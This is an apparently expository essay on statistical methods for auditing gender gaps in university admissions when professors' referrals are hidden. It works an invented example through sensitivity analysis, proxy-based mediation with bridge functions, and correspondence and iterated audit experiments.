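A search algorithm first lists the causal graphs that fit the correlations in the data, and the analyst removes those that contradict background knowledge. For each remaining graph, a program assigns every person a random value of the hidden causes and builds rules that reproduce that person's record. It calculates the effect of interest under those rules, revises the values and rules, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the reported interval. Rho and colleagues prove that a hidden cause needs only a limited number of possible values to represent any effect it might have. When it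 influences four yes-or-no variables, for example, 17 values are enough.

Rho and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to have a high score (above 5). They put the "spurious" effect of race, the part of the difference due to common causes of race and the score, at between 23.5 and 27.7 points, and the direct and indirect effects at zero.

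The zeros come from the graph, which has no arrow or chain of arrows from race to the score. Under that graph, the spurious effect must equal the whole observed difference, and the interval reflects only the uncertainty in measuring that difference. The result therefore can't show that COMPAS ignores race. Where the graph imposed fewer constraints, the intervals were much wider. The direct effect of being over 30 was between −24 and 0 points, and the indirect effect of being male was between −6 and +17.

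The graph would matter just as much for a hidden referral. This method assumes that nothing else in the graph influences the hidden causes. A referral that depends on gender violates that assumption, so the auditor must represent it with the arrow from gender to admission. If the auditor instead drew a two-headed link between gender and admission, the program would report the referral's influence as spurious, although it is an effect of gender.

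When the data cannot determine an effect, the sampler's starting assumptions influence which values in the possible range it draws most often, no matter how much data there is. An interval holding 95% of the draws may therefore leave out values that fit the data perfectly well. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest draws to approximate the worst case, and an auditor who wants to rule out an effect should do so.

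### How strong a hidden referral would have to be

Sensitivity analysis starts from an estimate and adds an explicit assumption about the missing variable. Suppose the chance of admission is

P(Y = 1 | G, X, R) = c + tG + 0.3X + kR,

where G is 1 for a man, t is the committee's own preference for men and k is what a referral adds. If the share of men with referrals exceeds the share of women by d at every grade, the conditional gap in men's favour is

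t + k × d.

The hidden referral's contribution, k × d, is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 in the referral process. That is the whole 12-point gap, so t is zero. The auditor knows only the 12 points, but can work out the committee's preference for any values of k and d that seem plausible:

| A referral adds | Referral rates differ by 10 points | Referral rates differ by 30 points | Referral rates differ by 50 points |
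|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 40 points | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| 60 points | 6 | −6 | impossible |

Negative numbers mean that the committee favours women. The last combination is impossible because professors would have to refer at least half of the men, and at least 30% of the men would then get in through referrals alone, but only 26% of the men with low grades get in. The same reasoning limits the referrals' contribution to 26 points whatever the values of k and d, so the committee cannot favour women by more than 14 points. These limits are much tighter than the earlier bounds because the formula assumes that a referral adds the same amount for everybody. That assumption would be false if the committee took professors more seriously when they praised men.

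Outside evidence can narrow the possibilities in the table further. For example, if natural scientists referred half the students whose emails they answered, the gap in their reply rates would make referral rates differ by only about 4 points. Even if every referral guaranteed a place, referrals would then explain no more than 4 points of the admissions gap. To account for the other 8 points, the auditor would need evidence of another cause or of a much larger difference in referrals.

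The total effect of gender on admission remains 12 points in every possible cell of the table, even where t is zero.

#### The robustness value

Auditors often have no idea what values of k and d to try. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, offer a single summary for linear regressions, the robustness value. It is the share of the unexplained variation that a missing variable would have to account for, both in the treatment and in the outcome, to bring the estimate to zero. With f as the estimate's t-statistic divided by the square root of the regression's degrees of freedom, and ignoring its sign,

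robustness value = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

A regression of admission on gender and grades for the invented university's 2,000 applicants gives a t-statistic of about 6 and an f of about 0.134. The robustness value is 12.5%, so a missing variable that accounts for less than that share of the remaining variation in both gender and admission cannot remove the whole gap. The referral accounts for 12% of the variation in gender and 13.1% of the remaining variation in admission, which is just enough to bring the estimate to zero.

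Cinelli and Hazlett designed the method for a hidden confounder, but it also works for a hidden mediator. The calculation uses only correlations, which have no direction, so a referral can "account for" someone's gender without influencing it. Adjusting for a confounder gives a better estimate of the total effect, whereas adjusting for the referral gives an estimate of the direct effect, and only if nothing else unrecorded influences both referral and admission.

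To judge whether 12.5% is a lot, analysts usually compare the missing variable with a recorded one. This comparison is least informative about referrals when the records look balanced, as they do at the invented university. Grades there account for about 10% of the variation in admission that gender leaves unexplained, but for none of the variation in gender, because men and women have the same grades. An auditor who thought the missing variable was probably no stronger than grades would conclude that it couldn't explain any of the gap, although it explains all of it.

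#### Methods designed for fairness

Several groups have adapted sensitivity analysis to fairness questions. Most of their methods deal with a hidden confounder. An auditor worried about unrecorded referrals needs to know where in the causal graph that confounder may lie.

In *The sensitivity of counterfactual fairness to unmeasured confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2020) start from a predictor that seems to give people the same result whatever their gender, and calculate how unfair it could be if hidden causes link the recorded variables to a given degree. Their method covers a hidden cause such as talent that influences both a rating and later success, but not a hidden mediator, which gender influences. Bhadane and colleagues point out that the method also relies on restrictive assumptions about the form of the equations.

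In *Causal fairness under unobserved confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2024) bound the effects of a protected trait along different paths. Bhadane and colleagues describe the hidden confounder in that analysis as influencing the protected trait. Such a confounder could matter for race, which shares causes such as family history and birthplace with many outcomes. It is of little use for gender in admissions, where common causes are hard to find, and it does not represent a referral that comes after gender in the causal order.

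*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes et al., 2024) takes a broader approach. The analyst draws a causal graph of what may be wrong with the data, such as mislabelled outcomes or missing people, and a program finds the range of values a fairness measure could take under that graph. Because the graph can contain hidden variables, it could in principle include a hidden referral. The method seems best suited to the university that opens files only on people a professor refers, where the auditor could set a limit on how selective the professors are. But the program bounds measures that compare rates between groups, and these do not isolate the part of a difference that runs through the referral.

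In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) study the allocation of scarce resources such as a new drug. They ask whether patients who would die without treatment receive it at equal rates in different groups. Doctors may rely on signs of risk that the data leave out, so the analysis allows for hidden confounders of the decision and the outcome. To deal with these confounders, the researchers use records from before the drug existed, which show how patients fare without it.

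Suppose those records imply that 90 of 100 patients would die untreated, and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of the treated patients would have survived without the drug, so the doctors treated at least 40 of the 90 who needed it. Applying this reasoning separately to patients with different recorded characteristics narrows the range. Byun and colleagues used the method on Paxlovid, a treatment for COVID-19. They found racial inequity, and hidden confounders as strong as important recorded factors could not explain it.

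Their method also allows for a hidden mediator, since it places no limit on what else influences the decision. If doctors gave the drug more readily to patients whom a colleague had mentioned, and colleagues mostly mentioned white patients, the method would count the resulting inequity in full, but it would not show that the colleagues were responsible.

For a university, the equivalent question is whether men and women who would do well on the course get in at equal rates. To answer it this way, the auditor would need results from a period when the university admitted everyone, which few selective universities have. Even then, the bounds might be too wide to use. Suppose such records showed that 40% of each gender would do well, as is true at the invented university where the referral raises the rating. That university admits 43.6% of the men and 36.4% of the women. Without grades or test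 scores that predict success, the auditor could conclude only that it admits between 0% and 100% of the men who would do well, and between 0% and 91% of the women who would. The true figure is 70% for both.

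## Estimating the effect of referrals from the traces they leave

Without data on referrals, the auditor could say only that their effect lies between −29 and +71 percentage points. But a referral may leave a trace, such as an email on the university's server or a name in a visitor book. Although some referrals leave no trace and some innocent contacts look like referrals, two such traces can be enough to identify the effect if they meet certain conditions.

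### An email log used as if it were complete

The committee that bases its decisions on grades and referrals admits 41% of men and 29% of women. Suppose an investigation gives the auditor a log of emails between professors and committee members. Emails in the log name 80% of referred applicants. They also name 10% of the others, because professors write about routine matters too. Grades don't affect the emails, so the calculations here average over grades.

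The auditor might treat a logged email as a referral. The log has emails about 38% of the men and 17% of the women, and the university admits 43.8% of the women with an email and 26.0% of those without. If emails named women as often as men, and these two rates stayed the same, the university would admit 32.8% of women. The auditor would conclude that referrals account for about 4 points of the 12-point gap and would blame the other 8 on the committee, even though it ignores gender.

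Treating every logged email as a referral makes referrals look less valuable than they are. Professors referred only 80 of the 170 women with an email, and the other 90 lower the group's admission rate. Comparing men and women with the same log entry doesn't remove the gap between them. Among applicants with an email, the university admits 58.7% of men and 43.8% of women, because a larger share of those men had a referral.

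*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern in linear models, where errors in measuring a mediator make the estimated indirect effect too small and the direct one too large. In its example, a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.80, which researchers often consider acceptable, makes the estimated indirect effect about 20% too small. At the invented university, the estimate is too small by more than two thirds, because referrals are so rare among women that false entries outnumber true ones. The direction of the error is predictable only if the log is equally accurate for men and women. According to *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (2024), errors that differ between groups can bias the estimated direct effect in unintuitive ways.

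### Two traces and a bridge function

Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators*, show how to recover the effect with a second trace. Let W be 1 if the log has an email about the applicant, and let Z be 1 if a visitor book shows that the applicant visited a professor. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". The traces must meet three conditions:

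- Among applicants of the same gender, grade and referral status, Z has no link to admission: Y ⊥ Z | G, R, X.
- Among applicants with the same grade and referral status, W depends on neither gender nor Z: W ⊥ (G, Z) | R, X.
- The traces vary enough with the referral. Statisticians call the main part of this condition completeness: if some function g of the referral averages zero among women at every value of Z, so that E[g(R) | Z, G = w, X] = 0, then g must itself be zero.

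With yes-or-no variables, completeness requires that women who visited a professor have a different referral rate from women who didn't. Emails must also be more or less common among referred applicants than among others.

The method also needs the usual assumptions of mediation analysis. For example, no unrecorded factor, such as a talent for research, may influence both referral and admission. Another assumption is that the referral a woman would have had as a man is unrelated to the decision she would get with any given referral. This assumption links different hypothetical situations, and Dukes, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2023), in *Proximal mediation analysis*, note that no study design can guarantee an assumption of this type.

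The next step is to find a bridge function, h, which gives a number to each value of W at each grade. The auditor chooses these numbers so that their average among women matches the women's admission rate at every value of Z:

E[Y | Z, G = w, X] = E[h(W, X) | Z, G = w, X].

Averaging the same numbers over the men's emails then gives the admission rate that women would have with men's referrals. With v for a value of W,

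E[Y(w, R(m))] = Σ h(v, x) P(W = v | G = m, X = x) P(X = x),

where the sum runs over all values of v and x.

#### Solving the example

Suppose 200 of the women visited a professor. Professors referred 30% of them and 5% of the other women, though the auditor can't see this. The auditor has these figures:

| Applicants | Number | Admitted | With a logged email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who visited a professor (Z = 1) | 200 | 37% | 31% |
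| Women who did not (Z = 0) | 800 | 27% | 13.5% |
| All women | 1,000 | 29% | 17% |
| All men | 1,000 | 41% | 38% |

Each group of women gives one equation:

0.37 = 0.69 h(0) + 0.31 h(1)

0.27 = 0.865 h(0) + 0.135 h(1)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.10 = 0.175 × [h(1) − h(0)], so the two bridge values differ by 0.571. The solution is h(0) = 0.193 and h(1) = 0.764. Among the men, 62% have no email and 38% have one, so the formula gives

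0.62 × 0.193 + 0.38 × 0.764 = 0.41.

If professors referred women as often as men, the university would admit 41% of women instead of 29%. Referrals therefore account for all 12 points, and the auditor has found this without knowing who had a referral or how accurate the log is.

The method works because visitors and non-visitors contain different mixtures of referred and unreferred women. Among women with the same referral status, visiting is unrelated to emails or admission. Bridge values that match the admission rates of both mixtures must therefore also match the rates of referred and unreferred women separately. The average bridge value equals the admission rate in each group, at 0.2 × 0.193 + 0.8 × 0.764 = 0.65 for referred women and 0.9 × 0.193 + 0.1 × 0.764 = 0.25 for unreferred women. Since emails depend on the referral and not on gender, the auditor can apply the same bridge values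 to the men's emails.

The bridge values are not themselves admission rates. If the log caught only half of all referrals, they would be 0.15 and 1.15.

With two yes-or-no traces, the indirect effect is the difference in admission rates between women with and without a visit, divided by the same two groups' difference in email rates and multiplied by the difference in email rates between men and women: 0.10 ÷ 0.175 × 0.21 = 0.12.

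#### A second route to the same answer

Ghassami and colleagues also give a method that reweights the women until their referrals resemble the men's. It uses a function q of the other trace, which solves

E[q(Z, X) | W, G = w, X] = P(W | G = m, X) / P(W | G = w, X).

In the example, each woman who visited a professor gets a weight of 7, and each woman who did not gets a weight of −0.5. The weighted admission rate is 0.2 × 7 × 37% − 0.8 × 0.5 × 27% = 41%, as before.

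With many grades or continuous test scores, an auditor has to estimate h and q with statistical models, which may be wrong. Ghassami and colleagues combine the two routes into an estimator that remains correct if either h or q is right, provided certain simpler quantities are also right. This protects against a badly chosen model for h or for q, but not against traces that violate the conditions.

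### Which records could serve as traces

An auditor can't check from the data whether a record meets the conditions on Z and W, because both conditions involve the hidden referral. The auditor has to argue for them from knowledge of how the university works. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) makes the same point about medical records and warns that "calling it a proxy does not supply an exclusion restriction". An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some other link is absent.

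**Visit records.** A visitor book may suit the role of Z. Z can depend on gender, so the method still works if men visit professors more often than women. But a visit must help the applicant only through a referral. If committee members meet visitors in the corridor and each visit adds 5 points to a woman's chance of admission, the gap between visitors and non-visitors grows from 10 to 15 points. The method then attributes 18 points to referrals instead of 12. Visits may also generate emails about times and directions, which would violate the condition that W doesn't depend on Z.

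**Shared schools.** Attending the same school as a professor could also serve as Z, since it may lead to a referral. The condition on admission fails if committee members favour former pupils of their own schools, or if some schools prepare applicants better than their grades show. A shared school is a poor choice for W because single-sex schools would make it depend on gender even among applicants with the same referral status.

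An email log may serve as W even if the committee reads the emails and is swayed by them, because the conditions allow W to influence admission. But among applicants with the same referral status, the emails must name men and women equally often. Suppose professors referred 10% of men and 10% of women, but routine emails named 20% of the unreferred men and only 10% of the unreferred women. The method would then estimate an effect of 5 points, although the true effect is zero.

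The opposite error seems just as likely. If professors tend to refer women by email but men in conversation, the log might contain 80% of women's referrals and 40% of men's. Emails would then appear for 22% of the men, and the method would find about 3 of the 12 points. So a low estimate from an email log is weak evidence that referrals don't matter, especially at a university where people have reason to keep favours out of writing.

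### Weak traces and small samples

The auditor's estimate of 12 points is imprecise because it is a ratio and only 200 women visited a professor. With 1,000 applicants of each gender, its standard error is about 4.7 points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 21 points. The total effect of gender has a standard error of 2.1 points. Estimating the effect of the referral path with the same precision would take about five times as many applicants.

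Treating emails as referrals would give a much narrower interval, about 2 to 6 points, that excludes the true value. Schuler and colleagues note that researchers sometimes prefer an uncorrected estimate because it is more precise and may give a more powerful test of whether an indirect effect exists. An auditor could defend that choice when asking only whether referrals matter, but not when deciding how much of the gap to blame on the committee.

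A weaker trace makes the estimate far less precise. If professors referred 14% of visitors and 9% of the other women, the two groups' email rates would differ by only 3.5 points, and the estimate's standard error would exceed 20 points. The same problem arises in studies that use genetic variants as instrumental variables. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* gives the usual rule that the F-statistic, a measure of an instrument's strength, should exceed 10. In its simulations, weak instruments biased estimates of the indirect effect, most of all when the outcome was yes-or-no and common, as admission often is. The F-statistic for the link between visits and emails is well above 10 in the main example but only about 1 with the weaker trace.

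Ghassami and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated data that met all the conditions. In the simplest mediation setting, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 96% to 97% of 1,000 runs, with samples of 4,000 to 8,000. When the hidden mediator and each trace had two dimensions and there were five background variables, the intervals were seven to eight times as wide. A university with a few hundred applicants could not expect useful estimates from a model this complicated.

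### When one trace is missing or referrals differ in strength

An auditor who has only the email log (W) can still narrow the range of possible indirect effects. In *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables*, Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues (2023) derive bounds that need only W, provided that a bridge function with no negative values exists. Having an email in the log is 0.38/0.17 = 2.24 times as common among men as among women, and having none is 0.62/0.83 = 0.75 times as common. Multiplying the women's admission rate of 29% by these ratios shows that between 22% and 65% of women would get in if they were referred as men are. The indirect effect therefore lies between −7 and +36 percentage points. These bounds are less than half as wide as those computed without any trace data, but they still include zero.

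If the auditor knew how accurate the log was, perhaps from interviews about a sample of applicants, one trace could give a single answer. *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* develops corrections for cases where the accuracy is unknown. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) describes software for such problems and applies it to American birth records, in which a diagnosis of high blood pressure in pregnancy is an imperfect record of the condition. The analysis estimates the accuracy of the diagnosis separately by the month prenatal care began. A referral log could likewise be more accurate for applicants who had been in touch with the university for longer.

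Referrals may also vary in strength. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser, 2025) explains that completeness requires a trace to have at least as many categories as the hidden variable. If no referral, a brief mention and a warm recommendation had different effects, the hidden variable would have three categories, and a yes-or-no visit record, with only two, would not be enough. Two such records together have four possible values, which could be enough if they varied with the strength of the referral. In general, the data can't confirm that completeness holds.

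Guo and colleagues compare bridge functions with array decomposition, which reconstructs the hidden variable's whole distribution. For a hidden mediator, array decomposition requires W, Z and admission to be independent of one another among applicants with the same gender and referral status. This rules out any influence of the email itself on the committee, which bridge functions allow. The auditor also learns how many women had referrals and how often the log recorded them, which the bridge function doesn't reveal. The calculation divides applicants into two groups without showing which group had the referrals, so the auditor must add an assumption, such as that emails are more common among referred applicants.

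The usual version also assumes that W is equally accurate for men and women. But with that assumption about emails, an auditor could run the decomposition separately for each gender and compare the results. Given enough data and independent traces, the comparison would show if the log had recorded 80% of women's referrals but 40% of men's. This seems to be the most useful check available on an email log, since unequal logging is the biggest threat to the bridge method.

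### Hidden mediators and hidden confounders

Most methods that use traces, which statisticians usually call proxies, were developed for hidden confounders. Dukes and colleagues assume that the analyst has recorded the mediator but not a common cause of the treatment, mediator and outcome. In their example, a job-training programme may reduce crime by getting people into work, and motivation may affect enrolment, employment and crime. In admissions, a method like theirs might suit a university that kept a full list of referrals but no record of research talent. The traces would then have to be traces of talent. An email about a referral would not qualify, because the referral produces the email.

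Two methods also deal with hidden confounders of a recorded mediator. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) covers confounding that the treatment causes. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (Guo, Wen and Shpitser, 2026) estimates a treatment's total effect when recorded mediators carry all of it and hidden causes influence the treatment, mediators and outcome. A gender audit rarely needs the second method, because comparing admission rates already gives the total effect.

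*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) comes closer to the referral problem. It covers a hidden variable that follows the treatment and influences both a recorded mediator and the outcome. A referral fits this description when it affects both the rating and the admission decision. With two traces of the referral, the method estimates the effect of gender on admission that passes through the rating but not through the referral. An auditor could use it to check whether the committee rates women lower for reasons unrelated to referrals.

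In simulations with 1,000 people, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 92% to 93% of runs. Treating one or both traces as if they were the hidden variable lowered this to between 21% and 34%, and using both was no better than using one.

Wu and colleagues also applied the method to American survey data on high-school tracks and adult wages. Test scores are the recorded mediator, and traits such as self-discipline are the hidden variable. For Z they use lateness, absences and homework time, and for W they use suspensions, fights and arrests. They estimate that the college-preparatory track raises wages by $3.18 an hour through its effect on test scores if the hidden traits are those the college-preparatory track produces. If the traits are those the general track produces, they estimate that the same path lowers wages by $3.47 an hour.

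Both estimates depend on the assumption that a pupil's track affects suspensions, fights and arrests only through the hidden traits. That is doubtful, because schools may punish the same behaviour differently on the two tracks, and a pupil's track also determines which classmates they might fight with.

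## Experiments with matched applications

Estimates from traces depend on conditions that an auditor can't check in the records. An experimenter avoids several of these conditions by writing the applications. In a correspondence audit, researchers send out fictitious applications that differ only in a detail that signals gender or race, usually the name, and compare the responses. Milkman and colleagues' emails to professors were one such audit. In the best-known study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in 2001 and 2002. Employers showed interest in résumés with typically white names 50% more often than in the same résumés with typically Black names, according to Chicago Booth's *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination*.

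*Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) cites a count of more than ninety experiments with matched applications between 2005 and 2016, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the method as widely considered the gold standard for detecting discrimination. A university can't attribute a difference in outcomes to a legitimate factor missing from the file, because the applicants are fictitious and have only the talent and experience the researcher gave them. Names may still suggest more than gender, such as family income, and one remedy is to vary several traits independently in the same experiment. The format of the test can also affect the result, as *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) suggests for audits of AI screeners.

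### What a correspondence audit finds at the invented university

Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 fictitious applications to the committee, which bases its decisions on grades and referrals. Half carry men's names and half women's, and half of each group have high grades. No professor has met these applicants, so nobody refers them. The committee admits 10% of those with low grades and 40% of those with high grades, whatever the name. The researcher finds an admission rate of 25% for both genders, but the same committee admits 41% of real men and 29% of real women.

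In the causal graph, the name stands for gender as the committee perceives it. The researcher chooses the grades, and the referral is "none" for everyone, which removes the arrow from gender to referral. Only a direct arrow from gender to admission could still affect the result, so the audit measures the controlled direct effect with nobody referred. Without that direct arrow, the result would be zero even if professors referred every real man and no real woman.

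| Process | Gap among real applicants, in points | Gap in the correspondence audit, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Men get more referrals | 12 | 0 |
| Committee marks women down | 12 | 12 |
| Men more often have laboratory experience that the file omits | 12 | 0 |
| Men get more referrals, and the committee gives women's referrals less weight | 17 | 0 |

The first three processes produce the same admissions file, but the experiment identifies the committee that marks women down. If the file shows a 12-point gap and the experiment shows none, the auditor also learns that the cause is something real applicants have and fictitious ones lack.

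In the last row, the committee treats men and women differently only when somebody refers them. The experiment misses this direct effect because nobody refers its fictitious applicants. To detect it, the researcher would have to give the male and female applicants the same referrals.

A finding of no discrimination is therefore weak evidence about a university where referrals count, and so is a finding that favours women. In *Exploring Gender Discrimination* (Zanoni, Duryea and Paredes, 2025), 392 recruiters in urban Ecuador judged equivalent male and female candidates and preferred the women by 10%. Women could still fare worse overall in such a market if men more often had someone to recommend them.

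### The iterated audit

In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) propose a design they call an iterated audit, which also covers earlier decisions. Their October 2024 manuscript gives the definitions and effect sizes, and mentions word-of-mouth recruitment as a practice that a conventional audit would not detect.

The design treats hiring or admissions as a series of decisions, each of which can change what the next decision maker knows about a candidate. The researcher chooses a final decision to study and the earlier decisions to include, and then separates three quantities:

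- Total discrimination is the difference in average outcome between men and women who had the same qualifications when they reached the first of the included decisions.
- Direct discrimination is the difference in how the final decision maker treats men and women about whom they have the same information.
- Systemic discrimination is the rest, which arises because discrimination in the earlier decisions changed that information.

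If the professor's decision to refer comes before the committee's decision, the invented university has 12 points of total discrimination, all of it systemic and none of it direct.

The stage at which an experiment starts can reverse its result. In the manuscript's hypothetical example, a nurse writes down a patient's history and a doctor then decides whether to recommend cancer screening. One economist gives the doctor identical notes for Black and white patients and finds that the doctor recommends screening somewhat less often for the white patients. Another lets the nurse write the notes and finds a slight advantage for white patients, because the nurse records their histories in more serious language. The doctor partly corrects for the nurse's bias, and the first experiment measures only that correction.

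If men ask for referrals more often than women, the starting point also determines whether that difference counts as discrimination. Bohren and colleagues say it is still debated whether differences in people's own choices, such as whether to ask for a raise, should count. Researchers who think they should can include a student's decision to ask for a referral among the earlier decisions.

#### Dividing the total

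The split is not always unique. In the earlier example of a committee that discounts women's referrals, the university admits 40% of men and 23% of women, and would admit 32% of women if professors referred them as often as men. The total of 17 points then consists of 8 points of direct discrimination (40 − 32) and 9 points of systemic discrimination (32 − 23).

The researcher could also calculate how men would fare with women's referrals. The university would admit 25% of them, so the direct part would be 25 − 23 = 2 points and the systemic part 40 − 25 = 15. Bohren and colleagues define both versions and their average, which here is 5 points direct and 12 systemic. The versions agree when a referral adds the same amount to everyone's chance of admission.

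#### The constructive and experimental versions

In the constructive version, the researcher measures each step separately and combines the results. At the invented university, the researcher would measure how often professors refer otherwise identical men and women and how much a referral helps an applicant, then multiply the difference in referral rates by the size of that benefit.

In the experimental version, the researcher gives the final decision maker applications that already contain the consequences of the earlier decision, in realistic proportions, and compares the outcomes. This method suits information such as letters, which differ in too many ways to measure the effect of each difference.

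Both versions improve on adding up the direct discrimination found at each stage, because a small bias in an early decision can have large effects if later decisions depend heavily on that decision, and none if later decision makers correct for the bias.

Bohren and colleagues used the constructive version to study race and work experience, sending matched résumés to American automotive firms. Employers called back 25.6% of inexperienced applicants with white names and 13.2% of those with Black names. Among applicants with one previous job, the rates were 31% and 27%. An ordinary audit of experienced applicants would show a gap of only 4 points.

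But discrimination in the first round affects who gains experience. In a survey, hiring managers estimated that 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants end in a job offer. If each applicant applied for eight openings, the median number in the places studied, and the outcomes were independent, about 70% of those with white names and 45% of those with Black names would get a first job. Bohren and colleagues estimate that in a market of that size, nearly half of the total discrimination in the second round is systemic. The systemic share is smaller where jobs are very scarce, because few people of either race gain experience, and where jobs are plentiful, because nearly everyone does.

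### Letters written for men and for women

Bohren and colleagues ran an experiment with recommendation letters, which are the written counterpart of referrals. They wrote two résumés, one for a mechanical engineer and one for a computer scientist, and made a version of each with a man's name and another with a woman's name. They had ChatGPT write a 300-word letter for each of the four candidates. The letters for men were more formal and positive, and they emphasized independent action more. For example, one letter described a man as "self-driven", while another described a woman as "diligent". The researchers then had ChatGPT generate 25 letters in a similar style for each candidate.

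They combined the letters and résumés into three sets:

- Set A had men's names and letters written for men.
- Set B had women's names and the same letters, with the names and pronouns changed.
- Set C had women's names and letters written for women.

The participants were 296 hiring managers who had recruited for scientific and technical jobs and were looking for employees. Each manager assessed four randomly drawn candidates, rating from 1 to 10 how likely they were to recommend each one for the next stage and stating the hourly wage they would expect to pay. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers used their ratings to match them with real job seekers who had similar attributes.

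The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary between candidates. A positive number means that the first set in the comparison did better. The figures for A against B are the third row minus the second.

| Comparison | What differs | Hiring likelihood | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B (direct) | The name | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| B against C (systemic) | The letter | 0.27 | 0.43 |
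| A against C (total) | Both | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Neither difference between A and B is statistically significant, and the difference in wages slightly favours women. Both differences between A and C are significant at the 1% level, and the wage gap is 21%. A researcher running an ordinary correspondence audit would have seen only sets A and B and reported no discrimination. The conclusion in the published abstract is only that differences in the language of letters "can translate into" systemic discrimination.

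Keeping the letters on file might not have helped an auditor much. Bohren and colleagues scored them for standout language, independent action, and references to ability and leadership, all of which earlier studies had linked to gender. Controlling for these scores removed almost none of the gap between A and C. An auditor who relied on such scores could have concluded that the letters made no difference.

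### How far the result carries over to referrals

A language model wrote the letters because real letters for men and women describe different careers, so using them would have made it impossible to keep qualifications equal. The researchers checked that the four original letters showed the differences reported in earlier work, then asked the model for more like them. The experiment therefore measures the effects of such differences, but not how often real referees write this way.

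The gap may also be due to chance, because all 100 letters derive from four originals, two for men and two for women. If ChatGPT happened to write better letters for the two men for reasons unrelated to gender, the later letters could have carried that difference into every comparison. Hundreds of hiring managers can't average it out, because they all read variants of the same originals. This possibility is harder to dismiss because the familiar gendered language explains so little of the gap. Generating many letters independently for each résumé would be a better test.

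Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, studied people rather than a language model. In one experiment, more than 1,000 academic economists acted as recommenders or recruiters. The recommenders chose one of three letters for a hypothetical candidate. One letter stressed ability, one stressed hard work and one stressed neither. In another experiment, more than 2,000 college-educated people took part in a simulated labour market, where recruiters' pay depended on how well the person they hired did in a quiz.

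Recruiters again showed no bias against women and overall favoured them. Letters about ability worked best, especially for women. Recommenders as a whole showed no gendered pattern in their choice of letter, but those with stereotyped or uninformed views about gender chose ability letters less often for women, while the others chose them more often for women. The disadvantage from the letters was large enough to outweigh recruiters' preference for women only in the first group. Most recommenders chose the letter they thought would help the candidate most, but underestimated the value of an ability letter for a woman.

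So the mechanism in the ChatGPT experiment can operate with human referees, but its size depends on who they are. Evidence from real letters also suggests that the mechanism matters. In *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students*, Hirtle and Kovner (2024) find that women are less often recommended to top departments and that such recommendations affect first jobs.

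Hiring differs from admissions in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. The managers rated candidates separately and could have given all four a high score, whereas a committee with a fixed number of places must reject someone for each referred applicant it admits. Committees also have grades and test scores, which might make a recommendation matter less, but a call from a trusted colleague might matter more than a letter from a stranger.

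For an auditor looking for hidden referrals, the greatest limitation is that the researcher must choose which earlier decision to study. Bohren and colleagues chose letters and found that they had an effect. In the same experiment at the invented university, where professors telephone and nobody reads letters, all three sets would have the same admission rate. The measured total would be zero because it covers only the decisions the researcher has included.

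### When a recommendation decides who gets noticed

Another experiment in the manuscript's appendix is closer to a referral, because one person decides whether to put a candidate forward. Male and female workers did equally well on a test. Each of 199 recruiters then saw the gender and results of two workers and chose one. Each of 501 hiring managers saw one worker, with the test result included only if a recruiter had chosen that worker. Recruiters chose 64% of the men and 36% of the women.

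| Advantage for men in the managers' hiring decisions, in points | Workers with high scores | Workers with low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15 | 7 |
| Systemic | 9 | −4 |
| Total | 24 | 3 |

The systemic part hurt women with high scores, because managers often didn't see those scores. It may have slightly helped women with low scores for the same reason, though that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. At the invented university, a referral adds the same amount for everyone. But if real referrals draw attention to ability, the most able women will lose the most from not having them, and an average over all applicants will understate their loss.

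This was a small online market with artificial tasks, and the managers also discriminated directly. But the recruiters were people making real choices, which the researchers recorded and passed on. An experiment on admissions would need something similar.

### Building an admissions version

A researcher would first test whether professors refer otherwise identical men and women at different rates. One way is to show professors student profiles under men's or women's names and ask whom they would mention to a colleague on the admissions committee. In the second stage, current or former committee members would judge applications. The researcher would recruit them openly, as Bohren and colleagues recruited hiring managers, because an admissions office would check the transcripts in fictitious applications.

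If professors referred 40% of the men and 10% of the women, the three sets would be:

| Set | Names | Share with a referral | Admission rate at the invented university |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Men's | 40% | 41% |
| B | Women's | 40% | 41% |
| C | Women's | 10% | 29% |

About 245 applications in each set would give the researcher an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point difference between B and C. A smaller difference in referrals would require many more applications. Detecting the 1.7-point difference in admission rates estimated earlier from natural scientists' replies to emails would take nearly 13,000 in each set.

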